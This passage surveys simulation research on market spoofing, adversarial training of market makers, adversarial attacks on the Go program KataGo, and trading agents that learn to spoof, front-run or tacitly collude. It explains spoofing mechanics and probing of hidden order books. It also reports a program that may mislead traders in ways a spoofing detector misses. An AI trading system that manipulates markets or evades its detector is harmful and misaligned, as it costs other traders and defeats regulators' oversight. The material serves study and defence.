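| Hidden levels | Small changes in value, poor estimates | Medium changes, medium estimates | Large changes, good estimates |
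|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41,793 (100%) | 41,753–41,777 (100%) | 41,710 (100%) |
| 1 | 41,948 (0%) | 41,934–42,033 (0%) or 41,890 (71%) | 41,593 (0%) or 41,192 (100%) |
| 2 | 41,894 (0%) | 41,823 (90%) | 41,211 (100%) |
| 4 | 41,664–41,672 (0–8%) | 41,769 (62%) or 38,917 (0%) | 39,680 (0%) |

Hiding one level helps in the first two markets, but by less than 1%, and some confidence intervals overlap. When the asset's value changes a lot, hiding any levels does more harm than good, because a hidden order is often out of date by the time it becomes visible. Hiding four levels in that market stops spoofing, but only because nobody learns from the book any more, and the traders end up about 2,000 worse off than with the spoofer.

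A spoofer can try to find the hidden prices by probing. Suppose the exchange hides one level, and the two best bids are 100 (hidden) and 90 (visible). Without probing, the spoofer would normally have to bid at 89. Instead, it places a small bid at 101, which becomes the hidden bid and reveals the one at 100. The spoofer then cancels the probe and places its 200 units at 99, where they are visible but still behind a better bid. It risks having the probe filled if a hidden seller is waiting at 101.

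Wang and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that the effort and risk of probing exceed the gains. In every cloaked market they tested, some version of probing earned the attacker more than it had earned in equilibrium. With steps of two ticks, this required a limit of three to nine attempts at a time, and in one case a single attempt with a step of eight ticks was enough. The researchers note that so many orders might be impractical or attract attention. They also found that profits vary erratically with the number of attempts allowed, and that larger steps usually cause more probes to fill and reduce the profit. But the copper spoofer Coscia completed whole cycles in under a second, so needing a few extra orders would do little to hinder an attacker. The ordinary traders also couldn't change strategy in response to probing.

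### Ignoring one price level

Traders can also protect themselves without help from the exchange. The spoof order usually sits just behind the best bid, so Wang and colleagues let learners ignore the second-best price level on each side. Without spoofing, this did not measurably reduce their earnings. In the market with small changes in value, learners earned an average of 658 whether or not they ignored the second level. Ignoring the best level instead reduced this to 650, a larger loss than the 6.4 or so that spoofing costs each learner in that market.

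The attacker can respond by moving its fake bid further down, behind the second-best bid, but this is much less profitable. In tests against learners who read the whole book, moving the order cut the extra profit from spoofing from 42 to 11 in the market with small changes in value, and from 61 to 17 in the one with medium changes. A simple filter can therefore remove most of the attacker's gain even if the attacker knows about it. However, the equilibrium analysis doesn't include the attacker's choice of level, so it doesn't show what strategies the attacker and the learners would settle on.

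It also isn't certain that traders would adopt the filter. In the market with small changes in value, Wang and colleagues found an equilibrium in which all the traders ignore the second level and earn a total of 42,116 despite the spoofer, about as much as the best result for standard learners with no spoofer. But they also found equilibria in which all the traders read the whole book and earn a total of 41,687 or less. Those traders would all be better off if they switched to the filter together, but none would gain by switching alone.

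### Adjusting the price

Another variation keeps the whole order book but changes the learner's final price by a random amount. Bidding lower as a precaution against false demand usually reduced profits. Bidding slightly higher, and asking slightly less when selling, worked better. The standard learner considers only its current order, not later chances to trade, so it holds out for too good a price. More generous offers lead to more trades, and the prices of those trades give learners better information, which may be why the effect of spoofing fades sooner.

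These adjustments mainly improve trading, and protection against spoofing is a side effect. In the medium market, the best equilibrium with them reached 42,305 without spoofing and 42,126 with it. When traders combined an adjustment of up to 20 ticks with ignoring the second level, the total with spoofing rose to 42,321, which eliminated the loss. These figures are also higher than those for standard learners in a market with no spoofer.

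### Frequent call markets

On most exchanges, an order can trade as soon as it arrives. In a frequent call market, the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then executes them together. Liu, Polukarov and colleagues (2022), in *The Spoofing Resistance of Frequent Call Markets*, compared the two systems using similar learners and a spoofer who again bids for 200 units one tick below the best bid. The call market executed orders every 10 time steps. These are the results for 200 traders in two markets, one with a more stable asset value than the other:

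| | Continuous trading | Call market |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of spoofing in equilibrium | 18–29% | 0% |
| Spoofer's surplus | 4,749 to 6,664 | −23,405 to −20,796 |
| Other traders' average surplus | 4,709 to 6,049 | 5,517 to 6,739 |
| Fake units that filled | About 3 | 1,457 to 1,605 |
| Share of possible surplus achieved without spoofing | 62–68% | 75–77% |
| Share achieved with one spoofer | 50–52% | 60–62% |

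The spoofer fails in the call market because it can't see the order book change during an interval, so its bids go out of date and then fill. Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by slowing the spoofer down in a continuous market, where it could again lose heavily. A spoof order can therefore cost its owner almost nothing or a great deal, depending on how quickly the owner can cancel it.

Spoofing is less profitable in a call market than under continuous trading, but it reduces the share of possible surplus that the market achieves by about as much. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that spoofing has less impact on call markets is therefore true of the spoofer's profits but not of surplus. Because a call market deters spoofing by making it less profitable, it offers little protection against a spoofer who is willing to lose money.

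The spoofer here also uses a strategy designed for continuous trading. A spoofer designed for call markets might place its bids further from the likely price or cancel them just before each execution. To make such timing harder, the researchers tried intervals of random length, between 0 and 20 steps. The original spoofer lost even more, but it doesn't try to time its orders, so the test doesn't show whether random intervals would stop a spoofer that does.

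### Liquidity

In a liquid market, people can trade large amounts quickly without moving the price much. In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) added a market maker to a market with 12 learners and 12 non-learners. The market maker posts a ladder of buy and sell orders around the asset's value. In the most liquid of nine settings, the ladder starts 8 ticks from that value, with 10 ticks between orders. In the least liquid, it starts 128 ticks away, with 100 ticks between orders.

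The spoofer places a fake bid for 200 units and a genuine offer to sell one unit. It returns to the market only every 50 steps on average, so its fake bids can fill. The researchers compared three ways of choosing the genuine selling price:

- The baseline spoofer always asks one tick more than its estimate of the asset's value, as in earlier work.
- The tuned spoofer uses whichever fixed markup earned the most in trial runs for that setting.
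- The third spoofer uses reinforcement learning. After 2,500 training runs, it chooses a markup between 1 and 200 ticks each time it arrives, based on the best prices, the imbalance of the book, the time left and other signals.

All three spoofers made money in every setting. The tuned and trained spoofers did much better than the baseline, especially in illiquid markets, and hurt the learners more. The baseline spoofer helped learners in the more liquid markets because it sold to them at such low prices. Its low offers also pushed prices down, which worked against its own fake bids. An attack in a simulation may therefore look weak only because its selling price was badly chosen.

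The best fixed markup was 10 ticks in the most liquid setting and 140 in the least liquid. The market maker limits the spoofer in two ways. Learners see from its sell orders that a moderate bid is enough, which offsets the 200 unfilled units in their calculation. Those sell orders also undercut the spoofer's offer, so the spoofer has to ask for less. Speed matters more in the most liquid setting, where a spoofer who returned every 50 steps earned 34.5% more than one who returned every 167 steps, compared with 12.6% more in the least liquid.

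Gu and colleagues suggest that keeping markets liquid could be a natural defence against spoofing. But their market maker knows the asset's current value exactly and sets its quotes without using the order book to predict prices. A spoofer could mislead a market maker that does read the book, and its orders could then add to the problem. The study also keeps the number of learners fixed, so it doesn't show how many would continue to read the book. It cites earlier work by Martínez-Miranda and colleagues, which concluded that liquidity instead favours spoofers because it lets them trade faster.

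### Equilibrium among the strategies supplied

An equilibrium in these studies means only that no strategy on the researchers' list does better, and someone could always propose another strategy. Wang and colleagues say that such equilibria are provisional. In their first set of experiments, standard belief learning was the main survivor, but it no longer appeared in any equilibrium they found after they added learners who adjust their prices and ignore a price level.

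If a spoofer makes money in a simulation, the simulated market is vulnerable, and a better spoofer could only exploit it more. A successful defence, however, has only been shown to stop the attacks that were tested. In game theory, a strategy's exploitability is how much more a best-responding opponent can earn against it than in equilibrium. These experiments give a lower bound on exploitability, but a robustness guarantee needs an upper bound.

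The search can also miss equilibria, and when it finds several, it doesn't show which one traders would reach. This matters when one equilibrium has learners and another has none, as in the market where surplus with spoofing was either 41,815 or 39,502. The search also doesn't show that traders who adjust step by step would reach any of these equilibria. Çetin and Larsen found that even in Kyle's much simpler model, repeated best responses can move away from the equilibrium.

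The attackers are also less adaptive than the defenders in most of these experiments. They usually follow a fixed rule, and none has to avoid a regulator's detection software, a problem Wang and Wellman studied separately. Even the spoofer trained by Gu and colleagues can change only its selling price, not the size, position or timing of its fake bids, and it trains against learners whose strategy never changes.

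## Training a trader against a learned adversary

In most of the simulated markets above, either the attacker or its victims followed a fixed strategy. Adversarial reinforcement learning lets both sides learn. One program trades, a second earns a reward when the first does badly, and each adjusts to the other. This training exposes the trader to an opponent that searches for its weaknesses, but a different opponent may find others.

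### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Let J(π, α) be the trader's average reward when it uses strategy π and the adversary uses strategy α. The adversary's reward is −J, so the game is zero-sum. The pair (π*, α*) is an equilibrium if, for every π and α,

J(π, α*) ≤ J(π*, α*) ≤ J(π*, α)

The right-hand inequality is a robustness guarantee. Whatever the adversary does, the trader earns at least v = J(π*, α*) on average. No other strategy has a better worst case, so game theorists call this a minimax guarantee. It holds even if the adversary learns, and it doesn't depend on a limit like the certified radius. But it covers only the actions the game allows the adversary.

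Training may never reach π*. Consider matching pennies, where the opponent wins if the coins match. Suppose researchers train each side in turn to beat the other's latest strategy. If the opponent shows heads, the learner switches to tails. The opponent then switches to tails, the learner switches to heads, and the cycle repeats forever. Each new learner always beats the opponent it trained against and always loses to the next one. Neither side learns the equilibrium strategy, which is to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. Training both sides at the same time, in small steps, can reduce this cycling but doesn't always remove it.

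A good result for a trained strategy is therefore evidence of robustness, but not proof. Researchers usually estimate the strategy's exploitability, which is how far it falls below v in the worst case, by freezing the trader and training a new adversary to beat it. If the new adversary succeeds, the exploitability is at least as large as the shortfall it causes. If it fails, the trader may be robust, or the search for a strong adversary may have been too weak.

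### A market maker against its market

Spooner and Savani (2020), in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, brought this method to market making. They started from a standard model by Avellaneda and Stoikov, in which a price begins at 100 and moves at random for 200 steps. At each step, the market maker offers to buy one unit at a distance δ⁺ below the price and to sell one at a distance δ⁻ above it. Over the whole period, orders at distance δ fill at the rate

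λ = A × e^(−kδ)

Here A is the rate at which other traders' market orders arrive, and k describes the depth of the book. A higher k means the chance of a fill drops faster with distance. In the standard market, A is 140 and k is 1.5, so the most profitable distance is 1/k, or 0.67. At that distance, the trader makes about 103 trades and earns about 69.

The danger is that the market maker happens to buy more than it sells and is left with inventory whose price may fall. The price typically moves by about 2 over the 200 steps, so seven unwanted units could gain or lose about 14.

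At every step, the adversary can set three features of the market: the drift (the price's average rate of change over the period) between −5 and 5, A between 105 and 175, and k between 1.125 and 1.875. Both sides see only the time and the market maker's inventory.

For a game of a single step, Spooner and Savani prove that an equilibrium exists. If b is the drift over the step, H the inventory, and λ⁺ and λ⁻ the fill rates for buying and selling, the market maker expects to gain

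λ⁺(δ⁺ + b) + λ⁻(δ⁻ − b) + bH

The last term usually determines what the adversary does. If the market maker owns stock, the adversary makes the price fall as fast as it can, and if the market maker has sold stock it doesn't own, the adversary makes the price rise. The market maker places its quotes 1/k above and below the price it expects after the drift. An adversary that also controls A and k chooses the values that lead to the fewest trades. When Spooner and Savani trained an adversary that controlled only the drift in the full 200-step game, it learned the same drift rule.

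This adversary works much like a charge for holding inventory. A drift of 5 over 200 steps means the market maker expects to lose 0.025 per step on every unit it owns or owes.

### Comparison with an inventory penalty

Market makers can also learn to hold less inventory without an adversary, if the designer subtracts a penalty from their reward. The table compares the two methods. "Random" means the market's settings varied from one training run to the next but did not respond to the market maker. The penalty in the last two rows is 0.01 × H² per step, the best of the six that Spooner and Savani tried. The Sharpe ratio is average final wealth divided by its standard deviation.

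| Training | Penalty | Final wealth | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed market | No | 67.0 | 12.0 | 5.57 | 1.42 |
| Random markets | No | 66.7 | 11.8 | 5.65 | 1.36 |
| Adversary controls arrivals | No | 66.9 | 13.1 | 5.11 | 1.46 |
| Adversary controls depth | No | 66.9 | 12.7 | 5.27 | 1.45 |
| Adversary controls drift | No | 65.5 | 6.9 | 9.51 | 1.43 |
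| Adversary controls all three | No | 65.1 | 6.7 | 9.78 | 1.44 |
| Fixed market | Yes | 63.4 | 6.8 | 9.36 | 1.60 |
| Random markets | Yes | 64.0 | 6.7 | 9.54 | 1.60 |

Without a penalty, training against the full adversary cost the market maker 3% of its wealth and reduced the standard deviation by 44%. Almost all of this reduction came from the adversary's control of the drift. An adversary that controls only arrivals or depth lowers the number of trades, which gives the market maker no reason to hold less inventory.

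A simple penalty achieved nearly the same result. The market maker trained against the adversary earned slightly more and quoted a narrower spread, which is better for customers. Training against an adversary also means the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty, but they still have to choose the range of the drift, and doubling that range would double the effective penalty for holding inventory.

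The test leaves little room for improvement. With about 100 trades at 0.67 each, random variation in the number of trades alone gives a standard deviation of 6 or 7, however well the market maker controls its inventory. Several methods reach 6.7 or 6.8, so these figures can't show which is the most robust.

All the figures in the table also come from the fixed market, which has no adversary. Spooner and Savani report that the market maker trained against the drift adversary also did better than the others in random and adversarial markets. Training in random markets helped much less. Moving market makers into random markets raised the variance of their final wealth by 98% for those trained in the fixed market and by 86% for those trained in random ones.

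### An adversary that never trades

Spooner and Savani's adversary moves the price without placing orders or paying anything. It has no trading profit of its own, and its payoff is whatever the market maker loses. They describe it as a proxy for other traders who want to profit at the market maker's expense, but in some ways it is stronger than a real trader, who would have to buy or sell to move the price and usually couldn't see the market maker's inventory.

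The adversary is much weaker in other ways. It can move the price by at most 0.025 in one step, while ordinary random movement is about 0.14. A large sale that pushed the price down by 1 in a single step would be 40 times the adversary's limit, so even an exact equilibrium would guarantee nothing against such a sale. The adversary also can't spoof, because there is no visible order book and the market maker wouldn't read one.

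*Robust Trading via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the abstract of an earlier talk on the same approach, presents it as a way to make market makers robust to price manipulation. The 2020 paper mainly discusses robustness to errors in the market model, which is a more accurate description of what the experiment tests.

To check for an equilibrium, Spooner and Savani froze each side in turn and trained the other to find a better reply. Neither side moved away from its existing strategy. However, the check used the same training method as before, so it would miss any weakness that the method is bad at finding.

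This game allows a much stronger check. The market maker's behaviour depends only on the time and its inventory, which gives about 20,000 combinations. With the market maker's behaviour fixed, one could work backwards from the last step, calculating the adversary's best choice for each combination. This would give the exploitability almost exactly, and so an upper bound instead of a lower one, but only for adversaries that act through drift, arrivals and depth.

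### Market makers that can withdraw

Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2023), in *Robust Market Making*, repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm. They trained the adversary first and then froze it while the market maker learned, so the market maker only had to find a good reply to one opponent. These are some of their results, again measured in the fixed market:

| Training | Final wealth | Sharpe ratio |
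|---|---|---|
| Fixed market | 66.8 | 5.93 |
| Fixed market, with an inventory penalty | 64.6 | 14.56 |
| Random markets | 61.0 | 14.79 |
| Adversary controls all three settings | 57.7 | 16.54 |

Training against the adversary again produced the highest Sharpe ratio, but random training achieved more than four-fifths of the same improvement over the fixed market. In the original study, random training had made almost no difference. An adversary that controlled only arrivals or only depth raised the ratio to more than 13, but brought no gain in the original. How much a market maker benefits from an adversary therefore seems to depend heavily on the learning algorithm. Adversarial training also reduced profit more than in the original, with the market maker earning 14% less than the one trained in the fixed market.

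The main addition let the market maker stop quoting on one side or both. Refusing to trade is a natural defence against an informed opponent, and in Glosten and Milgrom's model it can shut down the whole market. Adding this option only raised the Sharpe ratio from 16.54 to 16.64, and the market maker still quoted on both sides 99.6% of the time. Wang, Ventre and Polukarov suggest that one more unit of inventory is too small a risk to be worth avoiding. The study shows that the original result wasn't peculiar to one program. However, its adversary still places no orders, and the study doesn't test the finished market maker against a new adversary.

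### Clustered orders and price impact

Yang and Xu (2026), in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, made the market itself more realistic by modeling order flow as a Hawkes process, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. In one setting, a trade raises the arrival rate of similar orders from 140 to 160, and the increase shrinks by 30% at each step.

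They also let trades move the price against the market maker. The price falls by up to 1 when the market maker buys a unit and rises by the same amount when it sells one. This is a simple form of adverse selection. At the maximum impact, the market maker's best reply is to quote 1.67 from the price instead of 0.67, which leaves it with fewer than a quarter as many trades.

Yang and Xu gave their market maker memory through an LSTM network that reads the last 40 observations, and trained it against an adversary that controls all six market settings. They compared it with market makers trained in a fixed market, in random markets and with the older adversarial method, testing each in 19 markets. They mainly used the average result in the worst 10% of runs instead of the Sharpe ratio, which measures robustness less directly.

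By this measure, the older adversarial method beat random training in only 9 of the 19 markets. The new method beat the older one in all 19 and random training in 18. Yang and Xu attribute the older method's failures mostly to clustered orders, fast trading and changes in liquidity. The direction of the price is a simpler explanation for many of them. The older method beat random training in all six markets with an upward drift and lost to it in all five with a downward drift. The randomly trained market maker ended its runs short about 1.5 units on average, compared with about 0.5 for the one trained with the older method, so it gained more when the price fell.

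The table shows the average result in the worst 10% of runs, for two otherwise standard markets and for whichever of the 19 was worst for each method:

| Training | Rising price | Falling price | Worst of 19 markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed market | −1.6 | 9.0 | −5.1 |
| Random markets | 2.6 | 15.2 | −1.8 |
| Older adversarial method | 5.7 | 10.7 | 1.0 |
| New adversarial method | 15.2 | 14.2 | 7.1 |

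A minimax strategy is meant to do well in its worst market, not to win in the most markets. By that standard, the older method did better than random training.

The reason the new method did so well is less clear. The study did not test a market maker with the memory but without the adversary, so the memory could account for most of the gain. All four market makers also seem to have trained too little, in which case a method that simply learns faster would look more robust. Spooner and Savani's market maker earned 67.0 in their fixed market. In the one of the 19 markets with the same settings, the new method earned 27.0, and the market maker trained in that market earned 15.0, the least of the four.

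Yang and Xu extended the original experiment by making prices respond to trades and testing in many hostile markets. But their adversary still never trades, and it chooses its settings only once, at the start of each run, so it can't react to the market maker's inventory as Spooner and Savani's could. The same restriction applies in their comparison with the older method. They argue that an approximate equilibrium isn't enough to show robustness, because a market maker that is hard to exploit in the training game may still lose heavily in markets it hasn't seen.

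### Attackers trained to beat one Go program

Researchers have tested trained defenders much harder in the board game Go, where they have repeatedly frozen a very strong program and trained a new opponent solely to beat it.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) traces the approach to Gleave and colleagues (2020), who attacked simulated humanoids that had learned a two-player game by playing against themselves. Those players were below human level, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) ruled out this explanation for Go. Its attacker won 97% of games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, at a setting where KataGo plays far better than any human.

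The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, then capturing the whole ring. One of the researchers learned to carry out this attack without a computer's help and beat several other superhuman programs with it.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of these ring-shaped, or cyclic, positions to its training. Tseng and colleagues tested the retrained KataGo and two defences of their own by training new attackers against each. Their first defence was nine rounds of adversarial training, in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and a new attacker then learned to beat KataGo. Their second was a new program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's. A defender plays better when it examines more positions before each move, and KataGo needs only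 about 64 to be superhuman.

| Defender | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with added examples, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with more added examples, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of adversarial training | 512 | 81% |
| The same | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows for the same defender involve different attackers. The attacker that won 91% of games used a new trick unrelated to rings, and training it took 6% as much computing as training the defender. Training the attacker that won 81% took less than 5%, but its win rate fell to 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions. The defences made attacks harder but didn't stop them.

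Testing only against old attackers makes the nine rounds of training look much more successful. The final defender lost a few per cent of its games against the attackers it had trained on, so it would have passed as robust in an equilibrium check that relied on those opponents.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, KataGo's developer explains why so many weaknesses remain. Cyclic positions vary in ring size, the groups inside the ring and many other features, so there are too many combinations to cover. An attacker that finds one winning combination has little reason to look for others, so the defender learns to handle that one and stays vulnerable to the rest. An adversary that trains alongside a market maker could stop searching too early for the same reason.

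As of 2026, the problem is smaller but not solved. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network combining two designs cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. This was measured on 24 existing games, not against an attacker trained to beat the new network. KataGo's creator says that it now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge, but that nobody knows how to make neural networks reliably robust to them (Go Magic, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, March 2026 interview). KataGo has since adopted transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that they misread complicated fights less often, but gives no results against newly trained attackers.

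### From Go to trading

Attackers had advantages in Go that they would often lack in a market. They could play as many games as they liked against a frozen copy of the program, and run its network on any position they chose. Losing those games used only computing time. On an exchange, every experiment costs money, and the target may change before the attacker has learned enough.

An attacker doesn't always need access to its target. The original Go attacker won 2.5% of its games against the vision transformer without further training, and the human expert beat several programs with the same idea. A trader could therefore develop an attack on a copy of common trading software and then try it on an exchange. The attacker also wouldn't need to be good at trading in general, just as the Go attacker wasn't good at Go.

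The market-making studies include no comparable test. In such a test, the trained market maker would stop learning, and other researchers would use different methods to train an attacker to make money from it by placing orders. The attacker could learn to spoof, trade on private information or push the price with large trades, none of which the adversaries used in training could do.

Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a population of opponents, which would help with the cycling in matching pennies. They also suggest a defender that keeps updating while attackers search for weaknesses. In a market, this would make an attack harder to reuse. But a trader that keeps learning can also be taught to trade badly, like the buyer that learned to bid $10 for an item worth $5.

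## Simulations in which algorithms learn to exploit other traders

The attackers in the KataGo work were trained only to beat it. Designers reward most trading programs for profit, and any harm to other traders is a side effect. Several simulations test whether these programs learn to exploit other traders anyway. Some do, but what they learn depends heavily on the actions the designer gives them and on who else is in the market.

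### Learning to spoof

García Arenas derived conditions under which spoofing is a market maker's most profitable strategy, but not how long a program would take to learn it. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) trained a Q-learning program that seems to have learned it within ten simulated trading days.

Byrd's market has 500 traders who place random orders around their own estimate of a share's value, and 500 who trade whenever the price differs from their estimate. Ten fast traders predict short-term price moves from the imbalance of the order book, so they are the ones a spoofer can mislead. The learning program can buy immediately, bid slightly below the current price, replace that bid when the price moves, cancel its orders, sell everything or do nothing. Each of these actions is legal, and no part of the reward is tied to spoofing.

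To check what the program had learned, Byrd used a detector, a neural network trained to recognise the action sequences of a hand-written spoofer. Its score runs from 0 to 1. The table gives daily averages. The losses in the last column follow from Byrd's averages for each kind of trader:

| Program | Detector score | Program's profit | Total loss of the ten fast traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner that can only buy, sell or wait | 0.000 | $405 | $14,000 |
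| Hand-written spoofing rule | 0.842 | $48,627 | $1.4 million |
| Learner with all six actions | 0.755 | $61,764 | $7.0 million |

The learner with all six actions received less than 1% of what the fast traders lost. Almost all the rest went to the thousand ordinary traders, who took the other side of the fast traders' mistaken orders. A fast trader that looked up its counterparties would therefore find hardly any sign of the program that caused its losses.

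The simulation's design made this attack easy to find, although nobody programmed it. The six actions closely match the steps in a spoof, and Byrd set the size of the bids. The program made an average of about $24,000 a day with bids for 750 shares and $121,000 with bids for 1,500. Its orders also reached the exchange hundreds of times faster than anyone else's. The fast traders never changed their strategy, even while losing an average of $700,000 each per day. A real firm would probably have stopped trading on the first morning.

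### Training a program not to spoof

Byrd then used the detector to discourage spoofing, in two ways. One was to shrink the reward. If the detector gives the last 20 actions a score of Θ, the program receives only 1 − Θ of the profit from closing a position, so a score of 0.9 leaves it with 10%. The other was to change how the program picks its next action. The program adds each possible action a to its recent history, obtains the resulting score Θ(a), and chooses a with a probability proportional to

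e^(Q(a) × (1 − Θ(a)))

where Q(a) is the action's Q-value. An action that would complete a spoofing sequence therefore loses most of its appeal.

Both methods reduced the average score, to 0.07 and 0.04 respectively. They also eliminated the unrestricted program's rare but very large losses, which probably occurred when its bids filled by accident. The program still made $20,000 to $22,000 a day, and Byrd concludes that it stayed profitable without learning to spoof.

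The fast traders' losses cast doubt on this conclusion. Together they still lost almost $800,000 a day, more than half of what the hand-written spoofer cost them and over 50 times what they lost to the learner that could only buy, sell or wait. The detector learned from a single hand-written strategy, so the program may have found another way of misleading them that the detector doesn't recognise. The low scores can't settle whether it did, because Byrd counts behaviour as spoofing only if it gets a high score. Byrd accepts that the method inhibits only what the detector recognises. Removing the program's ability to place and cancel waiting orders did rule out spoofing, but left it with a profit of only $405 a day.

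### Moving a price to profit elsewhere

Byrd's program could earn money only by trading the share itself. Many traders also hold contracts that pay according to a benchmark, a published reference price such as a share's closing price. A program that holds such contracts and is rewarded for its total profit could increase its reward by moving the benchmark.

Suppose each share bought raises the price by one cent, as in the earlier example of Kyle's model, and the program holds a contract worth the closing price of 1,000 shares. If it buys 500 shares at the close, the price rises by $5. The program gains $5,000 on the contract and overpays by $2,500 for the shares.

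This strategy should be easier to learn than spoofing. A spoofer earns nothing until it completes a sequence of actions, but here even the first share is profitable, because it adds $10 to the value of the contract and costs about one cent. The orders are also genuine, so a spoofing detector would not flag them.

### Trading ahead of a large order

An investor who wants to buy many shares usually splits the order into small pieces to limit its effect on the price. If other traders notice the pattern, they can buy first and sell to the investor at a higher price. Jafree, Jain and Firoozye (2025), in *When AI Trading Agents Compete*, tested whether a market maker would learn to do this.

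In the simulated order book, trades trigger further trades, and the price responds to what the agents do. The large trader buys or sells about one share per second, or roughly 5% of the volume traded by everyone else. The market maker uses reinforcement learning to learn when to act and whether to place or cancel orders at the best prices. The researchers tell it when a large order is present and whether the order is a purchase or a sale, so it doesn't have to detect the order itself.

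The market maker learned to profit from large purchases. Its Sharpe ratio rose from 40 before a purchase to 150 while the purchase was under way, but during large sales the ratio fell from 38 to −5. The market maker typically held six shares during purchases, which makes sense when the price is rising, but it also held four during sales, when the price was falling. With more training, its typical holding moved to two shares in both cases, so Jafree and colleagues tested the earlier version.

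The large trader's costs were lower when the market maker was present in the simulated market. These costs are slippage, the gap between the price when the order began and the average price the trader obtained. Slippage was 0.24 hundredths of a percent for purchases and 2.31 for sales with the market maker, compared with 7.05 and 10.36 without it.

This comparison doesn't show that an informed market maker is harmless. Any additional market maker gives the large trader more offers to trade against, and the researchers didn't test the same market maker without information about the order. The orders in the two tests also seem to have differed in length, since the baseline order ran for 300 seconds and the other began halfway through a 300-second session. The market maker clearly learned to use a predictable order, but the money it made may have come from other traders who sold to it before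 the price rose.

### Two speculators who hold back

In the simulations described so far, a single program learned to exploit others. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies programs that exploit other traders together, although each program seeks only its own profit and they can't communicate.

The simulations start from Kyle's market but use two informed speculators instead of one. In every period the speculators trade a new asset that expires at the end of the period, and both know exactly what it will pay. The market also includes Kyle's noise traders and "information-insensitive" investors, who ignore news. These investors sell when the price is above its usual level and buy when it is below, in proportion to the gap (500 units per dollar in the main experiments). The market maker mostly wants to avoid holding inventory,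 so it sets the price at which these investors absorb everyone else's orders. At 500 units per dollar, each unit the other traders buy raises the price by about $0.002.

Suppose the asset will pay $1 more than usual. These are the possible outcomes if the noise traders' orders cancel out:

| Speculators' behaviour | Units bought by each | Price rise | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 167 | 67 cents | $55.56 |
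| Both act as a cartel | 125 | 50 cents | $62.50 |
| One keeps to the cartel amount and the other takes advantage | 125 and 188 | 63 cents | $46.88 and $70.31 |

Both earn more if they hold back, but each could earn still more by buying extra while the other holds back. Dou and colleagues measure collusion by how far the speculators' average profit π lies between the competitive and cartel levels:

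Δ = (π − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

Q-learning programs then replace the speculators. Each program's inputs are the asset's value, the previous asset's value and the previous price, which together give 3,100 possible states. In each state it chooses among 15 quantities, so its table has 46,500 Q-values. The market maker estimates its pricing rule from the last 10,000 periods. Training continues until neither program has changed its strategy for a million periods in a row, and the researchers repeat the process 1,000 times.

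When there was little noise trading, the average Δ was about 0.75, and the programs earned about 10% more than under competition. But the 15 quantities they could choose from range only from slightly below the cartel amount to slightly above the competitive amount, and two programs choosing at random would have a Δ of 0.68. Δ alone is therefore weak evidence that the programs learned to collude, and how they react to each other is better evidence.

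### Punishment through prices

Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more aggressively for a single period. It earned more, and the other program lost. In the next period both programs traded aggressively and did worse than usual, then gradually returned to their earlier behaviour.

The programs can't see each other's orders, but the price reveals them when there is little noise. To test this, the researchers added an unexpected order to the noise trading. An order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's average trade produced no reaction. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all made the programs trade more aggressively in the next period, and by similar amounts. This matches a price-trigger strategy, in which traders hold back until the price crosses a threshold and then compete for a while. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, Δ fell to zero, meaning the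 programs competed fully, even though they could choose from the same quantities as before.

The threat of punishment can be enough to keep the programs from buying more. In the example, a Δ of 0.75 corresponds to each speculator buying 146 units and earning $60.76. A speculator that bought 171 instead, the most the menu allows, would earn an extra $1.88 once. A single period of competition afterwards would cost it $5.20, so the punishment doesn't have to be certain to deter it.

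Early in training, both programs mostly trade at random, and large orders do well against random ones. As random trials become rarer, both programs settle on large orders, which reduce each other's profits, so the Q-values of large orders fall. The programs learn from the remaining random trials that small orders earn more after a moderate price move. If both then place small orders, the price moves moderately again, which returns them to the same profitable state. After a big price move, the other program is likely to place a large order, and a large order is still the best reply. An outside observer would describe this reply as punishment, although neither program has any concept of punishment.

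### Collusion without punishment

When noise trading is heavy, a speculator can no longer tell from the price what the other speculator did. In the example, competition raises the price by 17 cents more than a cartel would, but noise orders alone move it by about 20 cents if they typically amount to 100 units.

At this noise level, the programs didn't react when the researchers added an unexpected order or forced one program to trade more. They still earned about 54 each per period, close to the cartel level of about 55 and above the competitive level of about 49. Dou and colleagues attribute these profits to a learning bias that makes the programs give up on large orders too soon.

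Suppose a program buys 167 units and the noise traders buy 100 as well. Their buying adds 20 cents to the price, which costs the program about $33, compared with $25 if it had bought 125 units. After a few such losses, the Q-value of the large order may fall below that of the small one. The program then stops choosing the large order, so it never learns that the losses were bad luck. A lucky result doesn't have the same lasting effect, because the program keeps choosing the large order until the average comes back down. Large orders are more exposed to noise, so they are more likely to be dropped by mistake. Both programs end up trading less, which benefits them both.

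This bias probably exists, but it may explain less of the profit than the researchers suggest. Two programs choosing at random from the menu would earn about 53 each, so a failure to learn would alone account for most of the gap between 49 and 54.

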